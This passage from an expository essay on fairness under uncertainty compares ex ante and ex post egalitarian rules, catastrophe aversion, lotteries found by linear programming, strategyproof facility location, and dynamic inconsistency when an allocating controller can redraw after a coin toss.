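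The effect is larger when more people are involved. Suppose ten patients each have a 90 per cent chance of a full cure. If their fates are independent, the probability that all ten recover is only about 35 per cent, so the expected utility of whoever ends up worst off is about 0.349. Ex post leximin therefore ranks a certain 0.35 for each patient above the treatment. An ex post OWA whose weights fall in equal steps from 10/55 for the worst-off to 1/55 for the best-off values the treatment much higher, at about 0.83. If all ten patients share the same fate, both ex post rules value the treatment at 0.9, which is each patient's own expected utility.

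Fleurbaey argues that it is reasonable to consider these connections, because the controller can learn something about the final distribution from them. If two people have opposite fates, it knows in advance that one will have everything and the other nothing. A controller might therefore choose the same batch for both patients, but only if realised inequality matters in itself. Someone who cares about Ann and Bob only as individuals would not want information about who else recovers to affect how either is treated.

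### Catastrophes

Many people have the opposite worry, that linking fates makes disasters possible. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney found a conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophes when the public faces risks of death. He argued that fairness favours spreading a given total risk more equally. Avoiding catastrophes means preferring a higher chance of fewer deaths to a lower chance of more deaths when the expected number is the same.

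The conflict already appears with two people, if the controller evaluates outcomes only by the number of deaths and follows expected utility theory. Let $v(f)$ be the value of $f$ deaths. Spreading risk equally means that independent risks of one half each are better than certain death for one person:

$$\tfrac14 v(0) + \tfrac12 v(1) + \tfrac14 v(2) > v(1), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tfrac12 v(0) + \tfrac12 v(2) > v(1)$$

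Under the second inequality, an even chance of two deaths or none is better than one certain death, which is the reverse of catastrophe avoidance. Moving from one certain death to independent risks changes the probabilities in the same way as moving from independent risks to a shared fate, so a controller that approves of one move must approve of the other.

Every ex post OWA with falling weights favours fairness in this conflict. If each person's utility is 1 for living and 0 for dying, the first death lowers the OWA by $w_1$, the second by $w_2$, and so on, so each further death lowers it by less. Ex post leximin goes much further, because it first minimises the probability that anyone dies. In a town of 1,000 people, it would rank a 0.9 per cent risk of killing everyone above a 1 per cent risk of killing exactly one person. An OWA would do this only if it gave the worst-off person more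 than 90 per cent of the weight.

An ex ante OWA avoids Keeney's conflict because it doesn't reduce an outcome to a number of deaths. It ranks equal risks above certain death for Bob, but its ranking doesn't depend on whether Ann's and Bob's risks are connected. One could therefore add a small penalty for cases in which both die, and the rule would still rank equal risks higher.

Peter Fishburn examined the choices more systematically in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (1984). He considered different ways to divide probability among the four possible results for two people (both live, only the first dies, only the second dies, or both die) while keeping the expected number of deaths fixed. He proposed six fairness axioms and worked out which can hold together, with and without expected utility theory.

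Evidence about what people want is mixed. A 1982 technical note, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, compared the certain loss of one unidentified life with independent risks with the same expected number of deaths. Its results suggest that most people were averse to catastrophes and did not favour the more equal distribution of risk. But a literature review, *Catastrophe aversion*, found more evidence against an aversion to catastrophes than for it.

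Fleurbaey replies that catastrophe avoidance may rest on an illusion. A $1/n$ chance that all $n$ people gain \$10 seems fairer than a certain \$10 for just one of them. By the same reasoning, a $1/n$ risk that all of them lose \$10 should be better than a certain loss of \$10 for one, and death is simply a bigger loss. The comparison is convincing for \$10, because nothing else depends on how many people lose it, but weaker for deaths, because if some people survive, they can look after one another's children and keep a town running.

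He allows for this in part. Besides the worry about later generations, he describes preferences for minimising the number of people who suffer a very large loss, which he calls triage preferences. Someone with such preferences might think it less bad for one person to die in pain than for two to die without pain. An OWA whose weights never rise with rank cannot represent this view, because the view requires giving up the concern for equality when losses are large.

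The probability that nobody dies also matters in a puzzle from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people will spend more to rescue identified victims than to prevent a larger number of future deaths. Suppose one trapped miner will certainly die without help, and 99 other people each have an independent 1 per cent risk of dying. A rescue would reduce the miner's risk to 10 per cent, saving 0.9 lives on average. Prevention would eliminate the risk to everyone else, saving 0.99 lives on average, but the miner would still die. The rescue gives about a one-in-three chance that everybody lives, so ex post leximin chooses it. Ex ante leximin also chooses the rescue, because the miner has the lowest expected utility.

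Fleurbaey doubts that maximin should treat death this way. Death shortens a life but does not necessarily make it a bad one, and an old miner who dies may have had a better life than some survivors. If the controller compared utilities over whole lifetimes, the miner might not be the worst off, and leximin could favour prevention.

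## When should a controller randomise, and how is the best lottery found?

A controller can create uncertainty as well as respond to it, because drawing lots is itself a policy. An ex post controller never needs to draw lots if it has a fixed list of options and knows what to expect from each. For an ex ante controller, a lottery can be strictly better than every option in it.

### What a lottery can add

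Suppose the controller picks option $k$ with probability $\alpha_k$. An ex post value is an expectation, so the value of the lottery is the average of the options' values:

$$V_{\text{ex post}}(\text{lottery}) = \sum_k \alpha_k\,V_{\text{ex post}}(\text{option } k)$$

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so some option in the lottery is at least as good as the lottery itself. Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2025) prove this for total utility in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization*. It also holds for leximin on expected order statistics. A lottery's expected utility for whoever turns out worst-off is the average of its options' expected utilities for the worst-off, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. It equals the highest only if those expected utilities are all the same, and then the same argument applies to the second worst-off, and so on.

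An ex ante OWA works differently because it assigns weights after averaging. The argument that its value is never below the ex post value applies here too, with options in place of states, so a lottery is worth at least the average of its options:

$$V_{\text{ex ante}}(\text{lottery}) \;\ge\; \sum_k \alpha_k\,V_{\text{ex ante}}(\text{option } k)$$

The ex ante value is concave in the odds. The coin flip, for example, has an ex ante value of 0.5 although it mixes two options worth 0.3 each. But a lottery can beat every option in it only if the order of people's expected utilities differs between the options. If Bob expects less than Ann under every available treatment, the ex ante value is linear too, and some treatment is at least as good as any lottery.

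### When one person would benefit more

Suppose the last full dose would cure Ann, which has utility 1, but would help Bob only half as much because he has another illness. The controller can't divide the dose, so its options are (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). If Ann gets the dose with probability $p$, her expected utility is $p$ and Bob's is $(1-p)/2$. Both equal 1/3 when $p$ is 1/3. A higher $p$ would leave Bob with less than 1/3, and a lower $p$ would leave Ann with less, so ex ante leximin gives Ann a one-in-three chance of getting the dose.

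An ex ante OWA doesn't always agree. When $p$ is at least 1/3, Bob has the lower expected utility, and the value is:

$$V = w_1\,\frac{1-p}{2} + (1-w_1)\,p$$

This rises with $p$ if the worst-off weight $w_1$ is below 2/3 and falls if it is above. With a weight of 0.7, the controller therefore draws lots at the same odds as leximin. That lottery is worth 0.333, while treating Ann for certain is worth 0.3. With a weight of 0.6, the lottery is still worth 0.333 but treating Ann for certain is worth 0.4, so Bob gets no chance. At exactly 2/3, every $p$ from 1/3 to 1 is equally good.

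So a tiny change in the weights can cut Bob's chance from two in three to zero. Epstein and Segal's quadratic function avoids this jump. In this example it gives Ann a 50 per cent chance when $A$ is 0, 60 per cent when $A$ is 0.2, and 100 per cent only when $A$ reaches 0.5.

Ex post, the worse-off patient always ends up with 0, and the better-off one has an expected utility of $(1+p)/2$, which is highest when $p = 1$. Ex post leximin therefore gives Ann the dose for certain, as does any ex post OWA that puts some weight on the better-off patient. With weights of 0.7 on the worse-off patient and 0.3 on the better-off one, treating Ann for certain scores 0.3 and the one-in-three lottery scores 0.2. An ex post controller's concern for the worst-off doesn't help Bob here, because one patient goes untreated whatever the controller chooses.

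The ex ante lottery has drawbacks too. It lowers total expected utility from 1 to 2/3, and it gives Ann a smaller chance than Bob precisely because the dose would do her more good. Someone who ties chances to the strength of people's claims, as Broome does, might think her greater benefit entitles her to at least an even chance.

### Finding the lottery with linear programmes

When there are many people and options, the controller can find the best ex ante lottery by linear programming. A linear programme maximises a weighted sum of unknown quantities, subject to limits on other weighted sums of them, and standard software solves large ones quickly. An OWA doesn't fit this form directly, because the weights depend on people's ranks and the ranks depend on the lottery.

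The solution is to rewrite the OWA using $L_k$, the sum of the $k$ lowest expected utilities:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (w_k - w_{k+1})\,L_k, \qquad w_{n+1} = 0$$

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, this is 0.4 times the lower expected utility plus 0.3 times the total. *An Efficient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Fair Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2018) notes that each $L_k$ is the optimal value of a small linear programme. The programme chooses a threshold $r$ to maximise $k$ times $r$ minus the total amount by which people's expected utilities fall short of $r$. The maximum is $L_k$, reached when $r$ is the $k$-th lowest expected utility.

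Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-objective Bandits*, combine these pieces into a single programme. They write it for costs. For utilities, where $u_i(j)$ is what person $i$ expects from option $j$, it becomes:

$$\max \sum_k (w_k - w_{k+1})\Big(k\,r_k - \sum_i b_{ik}\Big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad b_{ik} \ge r_k - \sum_j \alpha_j u_i(j), \qquad b_{ik} \ge 0, \qquad \alpha_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_j = 1$$

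Here $b_{ik}$ is person $i$'s shortfall from the threshold $r_k$. The best lottery never needs to mix more options than there are people.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues also consider a controller that doesn't know the expected utilities and has to learn them by trying options repeatedly. Their algorithm tries every option once, then adjusts the odds after each further trial to improve the OWA of its current estimates. Its shortfall from the best lottery shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trials. A simpler method would score each trial by its OWA and look for the option with the highest average score. That average is an ex post value, so this method solves a different problem, and they point out that it generally fails even when the best policy involves no lottery.

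Ex ante leximin requires solving a sequence of programmes, one for each person. Hartman and colleagues use a version by Włodzimierz Ogryczak and Tomasz Śliwiński, in which programme $t$ maximises the sum of the $t$ lowest expected utilities without reducing the sums reached in earlier programmes. This version uses sums because the second-lowest expected utility on its own is not concave in the lottery's probabilities.

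Suppose that whenever Bob gets the dose, the clinic also has time to treat a third patient, Carol, who would gain 1. In the first programme, the lowest expected utility can reach 1/3. Treating Carol only half the time that Bob wins would give her 1/3 as well, which would satisfy the first programme. It would also satisfy the second, because the two lowest expected utilities would still add up to 2/3. The third programme maximises the total, so the controller treats Carol every time Bob wins and her expected utility rises to 2/3.

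*Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) applies such objectives to patients who have a willing but incompatible donor and could swap donors. It compares patients' probabilities of getting a match, so its maximin and leximin objectives are ex ante rules. It also considers minimising the Gini coefficient of these probabilities, but acknowledges that matching nobody would then be optimal, since everyone would have the same zero chance. An OWA avoids this problem because it also rises with the average probability.

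If the people are interchangeable, the controller can simply maximise the total, provided that its policy treats people in the same condition alike. Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* for identical but separate processes, such as patients' illnesses, that compete over time for limited resources. If two patients are in the same condition and only one can have the treatment, the controller must draw lots.

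This is because an OWA never exceeds the average and equals it when everyone has the same expected utility. If everyone's expected utility equals the highest attainable average, no policy can have a higher OWA. Equalising prospects therefore doesn't lower total utility when people are interchangeable, but it lowered Ann and Bob's total by a third because the dose helped them unequally.

### When there are too many options to list

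The linear programme has a separate probability for every option, which is impractical when the options are all the ways to divide a set of goods. Five people can share 20 items in about 95 trillion ways. Hartman and colleagues show that the controller doesn't have to list them all if it has a solver that, for any weights on the people, finds the option with the highest weighted sum of utilities.

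Ann and Bob's dose shows why weighted sums are enough. If Ann's utility has a weight of 1/3 and Bob's has a weight of 2/3, both options score 1/3, and so does every lottery between them. The lower of two expected utilities can't exceed their weighted average, so no lottery can give both patients more than 1/3. The one-in-three lottery gives each of them exactly 1/3, so it is the best for the worse-off.

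Hartman and colleagues' algorithm searches for such weights:

1. It guesses a target for the lowest expected utilities and computes the smallest total probability with which a set of options could reach it. If the total is at most 1, a lottery can reach the target, and any leftover probability goes to an option that gives everyone 0.
2. This computation is a linear programme with an unknown for every option. The algorithm replaces it with its dual, a companion programme with the same optimal value. The dual has only a few unknowns, which determine the weights on people, but a constraint for every option. Each constraint requires that the option's weighted sum be at most 1.
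3. To test the constraints, the algorithm proposes weights and asks the solver for the option with the highest weighted sum. If that option passes, they all do. If it fails, the algorithm revises the weights.
4. The options that the solver returned along the way are enough to build the lottery, so the final list is short. The algorithm then adjusts the target and repeats the process.

When each person's utility is the sum of the values of their items, the solver only has to give each item to whoever has the highest weighted value for it, so an ex ante leximin lottery is easy to compute. An ex post maximin controller gains nothing from a lottery, so it has the harder task of finding the single allocation with the highest minimum utility. This task is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases.

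The reduction also works with an approximate solver. If the solver always reaches at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the highest weighted sum, leximin ranks the resulting lottery's expected utilities at least as high as $\alpha$ times those of any other lottery. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the lowest expected utility in the clinic is at least 0.3, compared with 1/3 under an exact solver.

The guarantee is weaker for everyone else. In the example with Carol, the exact solution is (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), and 0.9 times this is (0.3, 0.3, 0.6). An approximate lottery that gave all three patients 0.31 would qualify, because leximin compares the lowest values first and 0.31 exceeds 0.3. Carol would then get less than half of her share in the exact solution.

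If items are worth less to people who already have others, a simple solver guarantees a factor of one half. A randomised solver achieves about 0.63 with high probability, and improving on that is NP-hard. A randomised solver may fail, but the algorithm can call it repeatedly and keep the best answer, which makes the algorithm's chance of success as high as that of a single call. If the algorithm fails, it still returns a valid lottery, though possibly a poor one.

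Hartman and colleagues apply the method to admitting groups to an event with limited space, where each group wants to attend only if all its members get in, and to choosing which public projects to fund by lottery. In both cases the controller can get as close to the exact leximin lottery as it likes. The method relies on an option that gives everyone a utility of 0, so it requires utilities that are never negative. It therefore doesn't cover allocating chores or treatments that might do harm.

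### When people can misreport

So far the controller has known what each option is worth to each person. Barak and Talgam-Cohen study what happens when it has to ask. In their facility problem, the planner knows only where people report that they live. If everyone lives on a line and reports honestly, the midpoint between the two outermost homes is optimal both ex ante and ex post. Suppose Ann lives at 0 and Bob at 2, so the midpoint is 1. Bob could move the facility to his own home by claiming to live at 4.

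They therefore consider only strategyproof rules, under which nobody can reduce their expected distance by lying. They judge a rule by the worst-case ratio of the largest expected distance (ex ante), or the expected largest distance (ex post), to the smallest maximum distance the planner could achieve if it knew where everyone lived.

On a line, the planner can toss a fair coin between the leftmost and rightmost reports, $L$ and $R$. A false report can move either endpoint further from the liar's home but never closer. For someone who lives at $x$, the expected distance is:

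$$\tfrac12(x-L) + \tfrac12(R-x) = \tfrac12(R-L)$$

This is also the distance from the midpoint to either end, so the ex ante ratio is 1, which is the best possible. Ex post, the coin is again twice as bad as the midpoint, so the ratio is 2.

The best possible ratio ex post is 1.5. A rule by Ariel Procaccia and Moshe Tennenholtz achieves it by picking the midpoint half the time and each end a quarter of the time. If Bob exaggerates by a small distance $d$, the midpoint moves $d/2$ towards him, which reduces his average distance by $d/4$. The right-hand end moves $d$ away from him, which increases his average distance by $d/4$, so he gains nothing.

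This lottery helps even ex post, because no deterministic strategyproof rule has a ratio below 2. For any given set of homes, the midpoint is better than the lottery, as the linearity result implies. But a planner that always used the midpoint could not rely on people to report truthfully where they live.

| Setting | Best ratio ex ante | Best ratio ex post |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 1.5 |
| Plane | 1.09 to 1.598 | 1.605 to 2 |
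| Many dimensions | close to 2 | close to 2 |

In the plane, Barak and Talgam-Cohen rotate the map by a random angle, draw the smallest upright rectangle around the reports, and build at a random corner. This rule has an ex ante ratio of about 1.598. They also prove that no strategyproof rule can achieve an ex post ratio below about 1.605, so equal prospects are easier to approximate than equal outcomes. The true gap may be much larger than the difference between these two figures, because the best ratios could lie anywhere in the ranges in the table.

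The advantage disappears when locations have many dimensions, for example if they represent opinions on many political issues. Both ratios then approach 2, which the planner could achieve by choosing one person in advance and building at that person's home.

These ratios describe only the worst case and only the person who travels furthest. With just Ann and Bob, drawing lots for whose home to use has an ex ante ratio of 1, while choosing Ann's home in advance has a ratio of 2. If Carol lives midway between them, her expected distance when they draw lots is 1. Building at the midpoint would reduce this to 0 without increasing anyone else's expected distance, so ex ante leximin prefers the midpoint, even though both options have the same ratio.

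### Chance in the environment

Ann's expected utility is the same whether her chance comes from a coin toss or from existing uncertainty about the world. Suppose one of the two patients has strain X and the other has strain Y, and the clinic can supply a drug against only one strain. If each patient is equally likely to have X, the drug against X gives both an expected utility of 0.5, so an ex ante controller has no reason to toss a coin as well.

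Natural chance does not equalise the patients' prospects when the odds are uneven, however. If Ann has an 80 per cent chance of having strain X, the drug against X gives her an expected utility of 0.8 and the other patient 0.2, and the drug against Y gives them the reverse. The controller can equalise their prospects by tossing a coin between the drugs, which raises the lower expected utility from 0.2 to 0.5.

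Equal probabilities are not enough to make a draw fair, as the examples of the official who researches family trees and the number fixed years earlier showed. Work on randomised rules suggests some practical conditions for a fair draw. Barak and Talgam-Cohen's proof for the rotated rectangle requires that nobody can control the angle. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (Chen and Long, 2026), which studies goods that arrive one at a time, similarly assumes that the sequence of goods doesn't depend on the results of the draws. If an opponent could see each result before choosing the next good, no rule could guarantee even a small fraction of a fair share.

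Nobody should therefore be able to influence the draw, or predict it in time to exploit it. A coin toss usually meets this condition, and so could a natural event, such as whether tomorrow's rainfall in millimetres is odd or even. Patients' order of arrival does not, because some live closer to the clinic. A computer-generated number doesn't either, if a member of staff already knows it.

How often the controller draws also matters. Suppose Ann and Bob compete for one dose a week over ten weeks. A single toss for all ten doses gives each of them an expected five, but after the first week both know who will get the other nine. With a new toss each week, whoever gets fewer doses gets about 3.8 on average. If the controller instead tosses every other week and gives the next dose to the loser, each patient gets exactly five. Each patient's expected number of doses is five in all three cases,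 so an ex ante rule based only on that number ranks them equally.

### Guarantees for every outcome

A controller that runs a deliberate lottery chooses which outcomes are possible. In the setting that Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon studied, chance comes from nature and the allocation rule doesn't randomise. Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020), in *Best of Both Worlds*, look for lotteries that are fair in expectation and also fair ex post in the strict sense, meaning that every possible outcome is acceptable in itself.

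Babaioff and Frosh (2026), in *Near-Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness for Few Agents*, illustrate the aim with 101 identical items and two people. Giving everything to a random winner equalises their prospects. Giving each person 50 items and tossing a coin for the last one does too, and leaves them only one item apart.

Freeman and colleagues prove that when each person's utility is the sum of their goods' values, there is always a lottery that meets two fairness conditions. Ex ante, nobody expects to value another person's goods more than their own. In every outcome, any envy would disappear if one good were removed from the envied person's share, which is called envy-freeness up to one good (EF1). Letting people take turns picking goods in a random order doesn't guarantee the first condition.

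Their method simulates everyone eating their favourite remaining good at the same speed, and the fraction of a good that a person eats becomes their probability of getting it. Nobody envies anyone else's chances, because everyone always eats the good they like best among those left. Each person gets one good per round. They value it at least as much as anything another person gets in the next round, so removing the other person's first-round good is enough to end any envy. *Simultaneously Achieving Ex-ante and Ex-post Fairness* (Aziz 2020) gives a simpler algorithm with the same two guarantees.

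Freeman and colleagues prove that no procedure can always satisfy both conditions and also be efficient in expected utility. A controller that insists on both must therefore sometimes reject a lottery that would raise someone's expected utility and lower nobody's. This resembles the conflict between ex post egalitarianism and ex ante Pareto, though here it comes from limiting envy in every outcome.

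EF1 can also be a weak guarantee. In an example based on one by Babaioff and Frosh, three people share two diamonds worth 3 each and three rocks worth 1 each. A lottery could give everyone a rock and then give the diamonds to two people at random, for utilities of 4, 4 and 1. This satisfies EF1, because removing the diamond from either winner's share leaves one rock, which is what the loser has. But the controller could instead give all three rocks to one person and a diamond to each of the others, so that everyone has 3. Each person's expected utility is 3 under both policies, so the controller can distinguish them only by comparing outcomes.

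The maximin share is a better benchmark here. It is the most that someone could guarantee themselves by dividing the goods into as many bundles as there are people and taking the worst one. In the example it is 3, and the loser of the lottery gets only a third of that.

For three people, Babaioff and Frosh prove that a lottery over at most six allocations can give everyone at least 90 per cent of their maximin share in every outcome, and an expected value of at least a third of what all the goods are worth to them. The 90 per cent can't rise much, because in some cases no allocation gives everyone more than 97.5 per cent, even if the controller ignores expected values. For larger groups, the best guarantee they list with fair expected values is half of the maximin share.

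One way to choose a lottery is to equalise people's prospects and then make each person's result as predictable as possible. Babaioff and Grofman (2026), in *On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness via Sum-of-Variances Minimization*, test this by minimising the sum of the variances of people's utilities while giving everyone at least an equal share in expectation. The method works well when people value the goods identically, since every possible outcome then satisfies a stronger version of EF1. But it can fail with just two people and two goods if the people value the goods differently.

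Suppose Ann values the two goods at 0.6 and 0.4, and Bob values them at 0.9 and 0.1. If each always gets one good, a fair coin must decide who gets the one they both prefer, and the variances sum to 0.17. The controller could instead use a lottery that gives Bob that good and Ann the other with probability 5/6, and gives Ann both with probability 1/6. Ann still expects 0.5, Bob expects 0.75, and the variances sum to 0.1625. The shortcut therefore leaves Bob with a one-in-six chance of getting nothing, although the controller could always have given each of them something.

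In Chen and Long's setting, the controller must allocate each good as soon as it arrives, without knowing what will come next. It can equalise people's prospects by giving each good to a person chosen at random. But no deterministic rule can guarantee any positive fraction of a fair share in every case, even if each person may count one extra good that went to someone else. Chen and Long show that randomising can't provide this guarantee either. If every possible result of a random rule met the guarantee, a deterministic rule could meet it too, by always choosing the first person on a list to whom the random rule might have given the good.

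They propose two less strict standards. One requires a good result with high probability. The other finds the worst-treated person's score in each outcome and then takes the expectation, as an ex post rule does. If the controller draws separately for each good, this expected score falls towards zero as the number of people grows, roughly as one over the logarithm of that number.

Their own rule coordinates the draws by passing each good along a fixed list of people, each of whom keeps exactly one of every $k$ goods of similar value that reach them. Prospects remain equal, but the expected score for large groups stays at about 0.38 or higher. Randomising improves the worst-case score here because whoever fixed the sequence of goods could not anticipate the draws. A controller that knew the sequence, or had probabilities for it, could do at least as well ex post without drawing lots.

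## Does the controller change its mind once the coin has landed?

An ex ante controller tosses a coin for the last full dose because this gives Ann and Bob an expected utility of 0.5 each. Ann wins. Before handing over the dose, the controller evaluates its options again. Giving Ann the dose now means a certain utility of 1 for her and 0 for Bob. With weights of 0.7 on the worse-off person and 0.3 on the better-off one, that is worth 0.3. Another toss is worth 0.5, so the controller tosses again. The same calculation applies after every toss, so nobody ever gets the dose.

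The controller will keep tossing even when each toss makes the medicine less effective. Suppose the medicine loses a tenth of its remaining effect during each toss. Another toss is then worth 0.45 for every unit of effect that remains, which is still more than 0.3, so the controller continues until the dose is worthless. With these weights, it will toss again whenever the loss per toss is below 40 per cent.

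An ex post controller doesn't have this problem. It values a toss at 0.3, the same as giving the dose to either patient outright, so a second toss is never better than accepting the result of the first. If it can halve the dose, it prefers to do so both before and after a toss.

### Tossing the coin and then halving the dose

An ex ante controller can also abandon its plan when it has time for only one toss. Before the toss, tossing is worth 0.5 and halving the dose is worth 0.4, so it tosses. If Ann wins, giving her the dose is worth only 0.3 and halving it is still worth 0.4, so the controller halves the dose, and it does the same if Bob wins. Each patient ends up with 0.4, although each would have expected 0.5 if the controller had kept to its plan.

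Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, uses a case of this kind to argue against prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He targets the version that adds up a concave function of people's utilities. Chance first determines whether Alice or Bob is lucky. The controller then chooses, with no uncertainty left, between 1 for each person and an unequal result that gives the lucky one $1+\delta+\epsilon$ and the other $1-\delta$. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, a prioritarian chooses the equal result whoever is lucky, so each person expects 1 at the start. A plan to choose the unequal result whoever is lucky would have given each of them an expected $1+\epsilon/2$.

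The ex ante rule therefore violates a sequential version of ex ante Pareto, under which a plan is wrong if another feasible plan gives everyone a higher expected utility. Gustafsson argues that the better plan is feasible even though the controller will not carry it out, because the only obstacle is the very rule being assessed.

His argument carries over to egalitarian rules, and the dose is an example. For two people, an OWA with a weight of $w_1$ on the worse-off prefers the equal result whenever:

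$$(1-w_1)(\delta+\epsilon) < w_1\,\delta$$

For any $w_1$ above one half, some positive $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ satisfy this. Leximin ranks the equal result higher however large $\epsilon$ is. Ex ante and ex post rules also give the same ranking in these final choices, because nothing is uncertain by then.

Gustafsson concludes that ex ante Pareto is no reason to prefer the ex ante approach, since both approaches can lower everyone's prospects. This seems slightly too strong. An ex ante controller lowers everyone's prospects only if it can reconsider between the toss and the treatment. If the two happen together, Ann and Bob each get their expected 0.5, while an ex post controller refuses the toss either way.

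### Keeping to the first plan

One remedy is to bind the controller before the toss, for example by having the device that draws the winner also dispense the dose. Gustafsson points out that this works only if there is a way to bind oneself, though the builders of an AI controller could often add one.

Binding the controller is a disadvantage when something unexpected happens. If Ann recovers on her own before treatment, a controller bound to treat her wastes the dose. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) note in *When Fair Isn't Fair* that a consistent decision-maker never wants to revise a plan that already covers every piece of information that might arrive. Few real plans are that complete, so the controller would have to remain free to revise its plan because of medical news but not because of the result of the toss.

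The controller could instead keep to its plan voluntarily, because it counts the chance that Bob has already had. Andreoni and colleagues retell an example by the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abby and Ben. She strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. Abby wins, and Ben points out that by his mother's preferences she should toss again. She answers, "sorry kid, you had your chance," and does not toss again.

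Her answer makes sense if she still counts the result that didn't happen. Suppose the controller would have given Bob the dose on tails, and now considers tossing again after heads. Before the first toss, this plan gives Ann a one-in-four chance of the dose and Bob a three-in-four chance, so its ex ante value is 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.4. Halving the dose after heads would give Ann an expected 0.2 and Bob 0.7, for a value of 0.35.

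| Choice after Ann wins | Value from now on | Value from before the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Give Ann the dose | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Toss again | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Halve the dose | 0.4 | 0.35 |

Epstein and Segal's reply, with weights that depend on past chances, works in a similar way.

The drawback of these replies is that the available options no longer determine what the controller should do. Two clinics with the same patients and the same dose may have to act differently because one tossed a coin an hour ago. Gustafsson calls this a significant departure from consequentialism, the view that only consequences determine whether an act is right. He adds that the controller now knows Ann has won. By giving her the full dose, it knowingly chooses a gain of 0.6 for the better-off patient over a gain of 0.4 for the worse-off one. In his view, expectations from before the toss no longer matter.

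This objection is strong against someone who values equal prospects only as a way to help the worse-off. It is weaker against someone who agrees with Diamond that a fair draw matters, because that person already thinks it matters how Ann won. Gustafsson also finds it implausible that merely adopting a plan could change an outcome's moral value. He is probably right about plans, but a toss is more than a plan, because it gave Bob a real chance of winning.

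### Choosing a starting date

A controller that counts past chances has to decide how far back to look. Gustafsson argues that starting from the first event in the controller's model of the situation is arbitrary, because a larger model could begin earlier.

He considers starting from the first choice an agent ever faced. But suppose one agent makes the decision if Alice is lucky, a different agent makes it if Bob is lucky, and neither has faced a choice before. Both agents' histories then begin after the chance event, so both choose the equal result and everyone's prospects are again worse than they could have been. The same could happen if the clinic replaced its controller between the toss and the treatment. The new controller would start from a point where Ann had already won, and would halve the dose.

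Starting from the beginning of time avoids this, but it is unclear whether people who might never have existed had an expected utility then. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve have suggested counting non-existence as zero, or counting only the outcomes in which the person exists. A very early date also brings back Harsanyi's point about natural lotteries. Before anyone knew which bus would be late, Ann and Bob may have been equally likely to register first. If so, giving the dose to whoever registers first already equalises their prospects as of that date, and the controller has no reason to toss a coin.

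A system that runs indefinitely has a further difficulty, because people join it at different times. If the controller measured each person's expected utility from their own registration date, it would compare expectations based on different information. Suppose Ann had an even chance of a full cure when she registered, and has since won it. She would still count as having 0.5, so Bob, who registers later and is certain to get 0.6, would count as better off, although Ann will have 1. A common date that moves forward every month would avoid this comparison, but the controller could then reopen a draw from the last day of one month on the first day of the next.

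The most workable time to equalise expected utilities is probably just before each draw, with the controller bound by the result until it has handed over the good. Binding the controller prevents repeated tosses for the same dose. But because each draw starts afresh, a patient who has lost ten draws enters the eleventh with no advantage, unless the controller keeps a separate record of losses.

### What people do when they can revise

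Many people do something similar to tossing the coin again, though it may look like an error that only a badly designed system would make. Andreoni and colleagues ran experiments with 702 participants at the University of California, San Diego. In each task, 20 lottery tickets went to two poor families in Kenya, and the family with the winning ticket received \$10. A computer had already allocated ten tickets, and the participant allocated the other ten. If the computer gave eight to family A and two to family B, the participant could equalise their chances by giving two to A and eight to B.

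In the main experiment, participants made their choice and then learned whether the winning ticket was one of theirs or one of the computer's. If it was one of theirs, they got an unexpected chance to reallocate their tickets before finding out which one had won. The computer's tickets were now worthless, so in the example B had an 80 per cent chance of winning. In 44.3 per cent of cases, participants first equalised the families' overall chances and then changed their own tickets to an even split. In only 17.2 per cent of cases, they equalised the overall chances and then kept their original allocation. These patterns were much the same whether or not participants had practised making decisions after part of the uncertainty had been resolved.

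The revision undoes the original aim. Suppose the computer gives all ten of its tickets to A, so the participant gives the other ten to B. If the participant then redivides B's tickets evenly between A and B whenever one of them has won, A's overall chance rises to 75 per cent. B is like a patient who wins the toss and then has to toss again.

An ex post egalitarian rule would not require the even split that Andreoni and colleagues call "ex post fair". One family gets \$10 and the other gets nothing however the participant divides the tickets, so an ex post rule that treats the families alike ranks all divisions equally. The participants behaved more like an ex ante controller that recalculates after each piece of news. Many also cared how the tickets were divided. In a separate group, the researchers offered to raise the prize if participants gave all their tickets to the family they had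 treated less favourably. Participants refused 47 per cent of the time even when this would have raised the prize from \$10 to \$15.

One explanation is that people want equal overall chances but give in to temptation when they can revise. If so, they should welcome a way to bind themselves. When researchers offered 72 participants this option, they chose to bind themselves 40.6 per cent of the time, chose to stay free to revise 30.2 per cent of the time, and were otherwise indifferent. But most of those who bound themselves did not need to. Participants who had never revised in earlier rounds bound themselves more than 65 per cent of the time, perhaps to avoid entering their choice twice. Those who had switched to an even split at both earlier opportunities did so only 17 per cent of the time.

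Another group of 46 participants had to say in advance what the researchers should do if one of the participant's tickets won. Someone who cares about overall chances should repeat the original allocation, since it already settles who wins with each ticket. But 57 per cent of the instructions were for an even split, and 16 per cent kept the overall chances equal.

Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most people who revise are following a simple rule of treating the families equally in whatever choice they now face. The participants' own explanations fit this. None mentioned a conflict between the two decisions, and some gave "same as before" as their reason for revising.

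A controller trained to imitate such judgements one at a time would probably learn to reopen its own draws. The experiment gives little support for the argument that the controller should be bound by its draws because people want it to be. But participants could revise only once, and lost nothing by doing so, so they never had to consider that their rule might postpone a decision forever. Andreoni and colleagues also describe how reopening a decision can change what people do beforehand. If a government lets everyone buy fairly priced health insurance while they are well, but later forbids insurers from charging more to those who waited until they were ill, fewer people will buy it early.

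### When everyone gains from an early decision

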